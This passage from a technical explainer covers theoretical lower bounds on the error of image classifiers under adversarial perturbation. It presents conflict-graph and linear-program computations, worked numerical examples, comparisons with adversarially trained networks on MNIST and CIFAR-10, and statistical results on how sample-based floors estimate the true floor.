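The cycle in the example depends on training the classifier fully against an old attack. If the defender instead takes gradient steps of size 0.1 and the attacker responds after each step, the weight soon stays between −0.05 and 0.15. For linear scores, the defender can also put the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimize it directly. Balcan and colleagues show that this leads to a robust classifier. Training on a mixture of old attacks can also work. If a quarter of the data comes from the attack with the product 1.5 and the rest from the one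 with −0.5, the average product is 0, and so is the best weight.

Neural networks have no such guarantee, because their adversarial risk is generally not convex in the weights. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest algorithms that update the function and the attack together, instead of computing a new attack from scratch each time the function changes. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) connects the findings of Balcan and colleagues to robust overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under attack on new data falls late in training. It attributes this fall to the network memorizing non-robust features, which begins when training switches to smaller steps. The paper notes that existing equilibrium theory covers only simple models, and leaves a theoretical analysis of such training to future work.

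## How is the attacker-first value computed, and how does it compare with trained classifiers?

If an adversarially trained network still misclassifies half of the attacked images, the cause may be the network or the data. The attacker-first value with every classifier allowed helps to tell which, because it is a lower bound on every classifier's error rate under attack. If the bound is 0.1 and the network's error rate is 0.5, a better classifier could lower the error rate by at most 0.4.

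### Two classes

For a sample with $n$ images in each of two classes, Bhagoji and colleagues compute the floor in three steps:

1. Measure the distance from every image of one class to every image of the other.
2. Mark the pairs that are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. These are the edges of the conflict graph.
3. Find the largest number $m$ of marked pairs that have no image in common.

Every classifier fails on at least one image of each matched pair, so the floor is $m/(2n)$. Suppose there are three images in each class, with these distances:

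| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| A2 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| A3 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

With a budget of 1, the conflicting pairs are A1–B1, A1–B2 and A2–B1. Matching the closest pair first, A1 with B1, leaves no other pair to match. Matching A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead gives two pairs, so the floor is 2/6 = 1/3. From the same distances, the floor is 0 for budgets below 0.75 and rises to 1/6 at 0.75, 1/3 at 0.95 and 1/2 at 1.2.

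With 2,000 images per class, the first step requires computing 4 million distances. For the last step, Bhagoji and colleagues used a standard assignment solver, which needs at most on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ images per class. An ordinary computer can manage this for both $n = 2{,}000$ (about 8 billion operations) and $n = 5{,}000$ (about 125 billion).

### Many classes

With more classes, the attacker can also bring together groups of three or more images, and the floor comes from the linear program over such groups. Ten classes with 100 points each give 450,000 possible pairs and 120 million possible triples, and Penka puts the total for all sizes above $10^{20}$. The attacker can't bring many of these groups together within the budget, but a large budget can leave too many for a solver to handle.

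One remedy is truncation, which ignores all groups above a certain size. This only takes options away from the attacker, so the result is still a valid floor, though it may be too low. García Trillos, Jacobs, Kim and Werenski combined truncation with smaller samples, and argued that this works well when few classes overlap. But truncation to groups of at most $k$ points can never give a floor above $1-1/k$, because a soft classifier that protects every point with probability $1/k$ satisfies all the remaining constraints. For example, using only pairs gives a floor of at most 1/2, even if the attacker can make ten equally common classes identical and the true floor is 0.9.

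Entropic methods smooth the linear program by adding an entropy term that spreads the attacker's mass over many groups. They then repeatedly rescale the masses until each point's total is correct. A weaker entropy term brings the result closer to the exact floor but takes more rounds. Each round still goes through every group, so these methods usually need truncation too.

Penka's genetic column generation doesn't exclude any group in advance. It relies on the fact that some optimal attack on $N$ points uses at most $N$ groups, however many classes there are. The search starts with every point in a group of its own, which gives a floor of 0, and then repeats these steps:

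1. Solve the linear program for the current list of groups.
2. Pick groups that the solution uses, and add a point from another class or swap one point for another.
3. Add each new group to the list if the attacker can bring all its points together.

The floor never falls as the list grows, and it is valid whenever the search stops, but the search can get stuck below the exact value. Penka tested the genetic search on 1,000 points from ten overlapping normal distributions in the plane. A complete search of the same data found nearly 10 million groups at the largest budget. The genetic search, limited to 300 seconds, came within 1% of the exact floor at every budget.

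Checking whether a group can meet is easy under the maximum norm because the algorithm only has to compare the largest difference at each pixel with $2\varepsilon$. Under the Euclidean norm, it must find the smallest ball that contains the group, which takes much longer for images.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, also start from the conflict hypergraph. The full computation is too demanding in practice, so they study variants of the game that narrow the range of the optimal loss with less computation.

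### Floors for the cross-entropy loss

García Trillos and García Trillos extend the linear program to other losses. For cross-entropy, the constraints stay the same, but the defender now minimizes

$$-\sum_i w_i\log q_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of point $i$ and $q_i$ is the lowest probability of its correct label within the attacker's reach. Suppose two points of different classes conflict and have weights 0.9 and 0.1. For the 0–1 loss, the best choice is to protect the heavier point completely, which gives a floor of 0.1. Under cross-entropy, a probability of 0 for a correct label would cost infinitely much, so the best choice is $q=(0.9,\,0.1)$ and the floor is 0.325.

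The 0–1 floor is valid for cross-entropy too, because $-\log q$ is at least $1-q$, but here it is less than a third of the exact value. García Trillos and García Trillos also study a family of losses between the two, whose floors lie between theirs. In an experiment with 50 images each of the handwritten digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, their solver didn't converge for cross-entropy at large budgets in the maximum norm. In such cases, a loss from the family can still give a better floor than the 0–1 loss.

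### Measured floors and trained networks

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues compared lower bounds on the loss under attack with the losses of adversarially trained networks. They used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in three data sets, and attacked the networks on those same images. The attacker could move each image only a limited Euclidean distance.

| Data | Network | Accuracy without an attacker | Budget above which training failed |
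|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Three-layer network | 99.9% | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Three-layer network | 99.9% | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97% | 1.5 |

Below these budgets, the networks learned to resist some attacks, but their error rates exceeded the floor. The gap grew with the budget and was especially large for CIFAR-10.

The same year, Pydi and Jog computed floors for classes 3 and 5, using 5,000 images per class for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers). For CIFAR-10, the floor was 0 at a Euclidean budget of 3, twice the budget at which training failed for Bhagoji and colleagues. Both studies found similar results for other pairs of classes.

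In the maximum norm, the CIFAR-10 floor stayed at 0 up to a budget of 40/255, five times the usual 8/255. If no two images from different classes conflict at 8/255, the floor for all ten classes together is also 0 at that budget. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested at 8/255 still had an error rate of 51% on CIFAR-10, and conflicts between the known images explain none of this error.

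However, a floor of 0 only means that any two images in the sample from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest sample image then makes no errors on the sample under attack, but it has only memorized those images and may do badly on new ones.

To get floors above 0, Pydi and Jog added Gaussian noise to the images. They paired images from the two classes and applied the formula for normal distributions to each pair. With noise whose standard deviation was half the average distance between images of the two classes, the CIFAR-10 floor at a Euclidean budget of 3 rose from 0 to 0.25. Much of this comes from the noise: for two images at the average distance, the best classifier of their noisy copies has an error rate of $\Phi(-1)\approx0.159$ even without an attacker. The 0.25 floor applies to the error rate on noisy images. Pydi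 and Jog describe it as a limit for any algorithm trained on noisy images, but a classifier trained that way could do better when tested on the originals.

Dai and colleagues were the first to analyze how far classifiers with more than two classes are from optimal robustness on benchmark data. Penka computed floors for 3,000 test images from 30 classes of CIFAR-100, but didn't compare them with trained networks. At a Euclidean budget of 5.4, the attacker could bring together as many as 11 images from different classes, so considering only small groups would have missed much of the unavoidable error. The complete search took about 45 minutes at this budget, and the genetic search again came within 1% of the exact floor.

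### What the distance can consist of

Let $V$ be the floor on the training images, and $V_{\mathcal F}$ the lowest adversarial risk that any network of the chosen architecture can reach on them. The trained network has adversarial risks $R_{\text{train}}$ on the training images and $R_{\text{test}}$ on new ones, and the attack used for testing finds an error rate of $M$ on the new images. Then

$$M-V=\underbrace{(V_{\mathcal F}-V)}_{\text{architecture}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{train}}-V_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{optimization}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{test}}-R_{\text{train}})}_{\text{unseen data}}-\underbrace{(R_{\text{test}}-M)}_{\text{errors the attack misses}}.$$

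The last term has a minus sign because a weak attack makes a network look closer to the floor than it is.

Bhagoji and colleagues attacked the same images that they used to compute the floor, so none of the distance between the classifiers and the floor is due to unseen data. They note that stronger attacks might find more errors, which means the true distances are at least as large as the ones they report. Their experiments don't separate the limits of the architecture from imperfect optimization, so either could be the cause when training fails at a budget where the floor is still 0.

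Separating the two would require a lower bound on the error of any network with that architecture, which the error rates of trained networks can't provide. With three or more classes, part of the gap may also come from using a deterministic classifier, since the linear program gives the lower bound for soft classifiers.

### Why small samples give low floors

A floor computed on a set of images is exact for those images. As an estimate of the floor for the whole distribution, it is too low on average. To see why, let $V_n$ be the floor on a random sample of $n$ points. For any fixed classifier $f$, $V_n$ is at most the adversarial risk of $f$ on the sample, and the average of that risk over all possible samples is its true adversarial risk. Therefore

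$$\mathbb E[V_n]\;\le\;R_\varepsilon(f)\qquad\text{for every classifier } f,$$

and so $\mathbb E[V_n]$ is at most the infimum of the right-hand side, which is the true floor. The reason is that the defender can tailor the classifier to the sample. A larger sample makes this harder, so the average of $V_n$ never falls as $n$ grows.

For the two bell curves with a budget of 0.5, the true floor is 0.309. A sample with one point from each class has a floor of 1/2 if the points are at most 1 apart, which happens with probability 0.223, and 0 otherwise. The sample floor therefore averages only 0.111.

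In high dimensions, even a huge sample can have a floor far below the true one. Suppose a color image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a coin flip decides its label. No classifier can do better than guess, so the true floor is 1/2. With a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm, two images conflict only if they differ by at most 16/255 in every value. The probability of this is about 0.12 for one value and less than $10^{-2800}$ for all of them, so any sample anyone could collect would almost certainly have a floor of 0.

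A high floor is more informative. Changing one point in the sample changes $V_n$ by at most $1/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound on random fluctuations, applies. With a probability of at least 95%,

$$\text{true floor}\;\ge\;V_n-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

The margin subtracted from the sample floor is 0.087 for 200 independently drawn points, 0.022 for 3,000 and 0.012 for 10,000. A sample floor of 0.3 on 3,000 points is therefore good evidence that the true floor is at least 0.278, but a sample floor of 0 is no evidence about the true floor.

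### Statistical inference

In September 2026, Kim and Kwon proved more precise results for a game in which the defender may use any soft classifier and the attacker faces a smooth, strictly convex penalty that grows faster than distance, such as $(d(x,x')/\varepsilon)^2$. Their results do not cover a fixed budget, where a tiny change in the data can make the floor jump.

Their first result is a central limit theorem, which says that the fluctuations of $V_n$ follow a bell curve when $n$ is large:

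$$\sqrt n\,\big(V_n-\mathbb E[V_n]\big)\;\longrightarrow\;N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma^2=\operatorname{Var}\big[g_y(x)\big].$$

Here $g_y(x)$ is the optimal solution of the defender's dual problem. It is the minimum, over all moves, of the probability of the correct label after the move plus the cost of the move. It lies between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ is at most 1/2. For 10,000 points, the sample floor is then within about 0.01 of its average 95% of the time.

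The theorem requires $g$ to be unique. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove that $g$ is unique if each class has a density and a connected support, and the optimal attack leaves some of the data unpaired.

Kim and Kwon call this theorem only partially satisfactory because it centers on the average sample floor rather than the true floor. The gap between the two, which is the bias, can be much larger than the random fluctuation. Their second theorem centers on a true value, but for a smoothed problem that adds noise from a fixed distribution to both the sample and the real data. A confidence interval based on it therefore covers the floor for the noisy data.

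They also bound how well the optimal classifier for a sample, $f_n$, does on the whole distribution. If $f^*$ is the best classifier for the true distribution $P$, and $P_n$ is the distribution of the sample, then

$$0\;\le\;R(f_n)-R(f^*)\;\le\;2\max(2,L)\,W_1(P,P_n),$$

where $R$ is the risk against the paying attacker and $L$ depends on the cost. $W_1$ is the smallest average distance by which one must move the data to turn one distribution into the other, with an extra charge of 1 for changing a label. The proof uses the smooth cost to show that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so replacing $P$ with a nearby sample can't change its average by much.

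In $d\ge3$ dimensions, the average of this bound shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ if the data have a finite third moment. Halving it takes $2^d$ times as many points, or about $10^{236}$ times as many for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If the data are bounded and have a lower intrinsic dimension, any number $k>2$ above that dimension can replace $d$ in the leading term. With $k=15$, halving that term takes 32,768 times as many points. The actual error may shrink faster than this upper bound. The bound applies to the best of all soft classifiers on the sample, and Kim and Kwon leave neural networks to future work.
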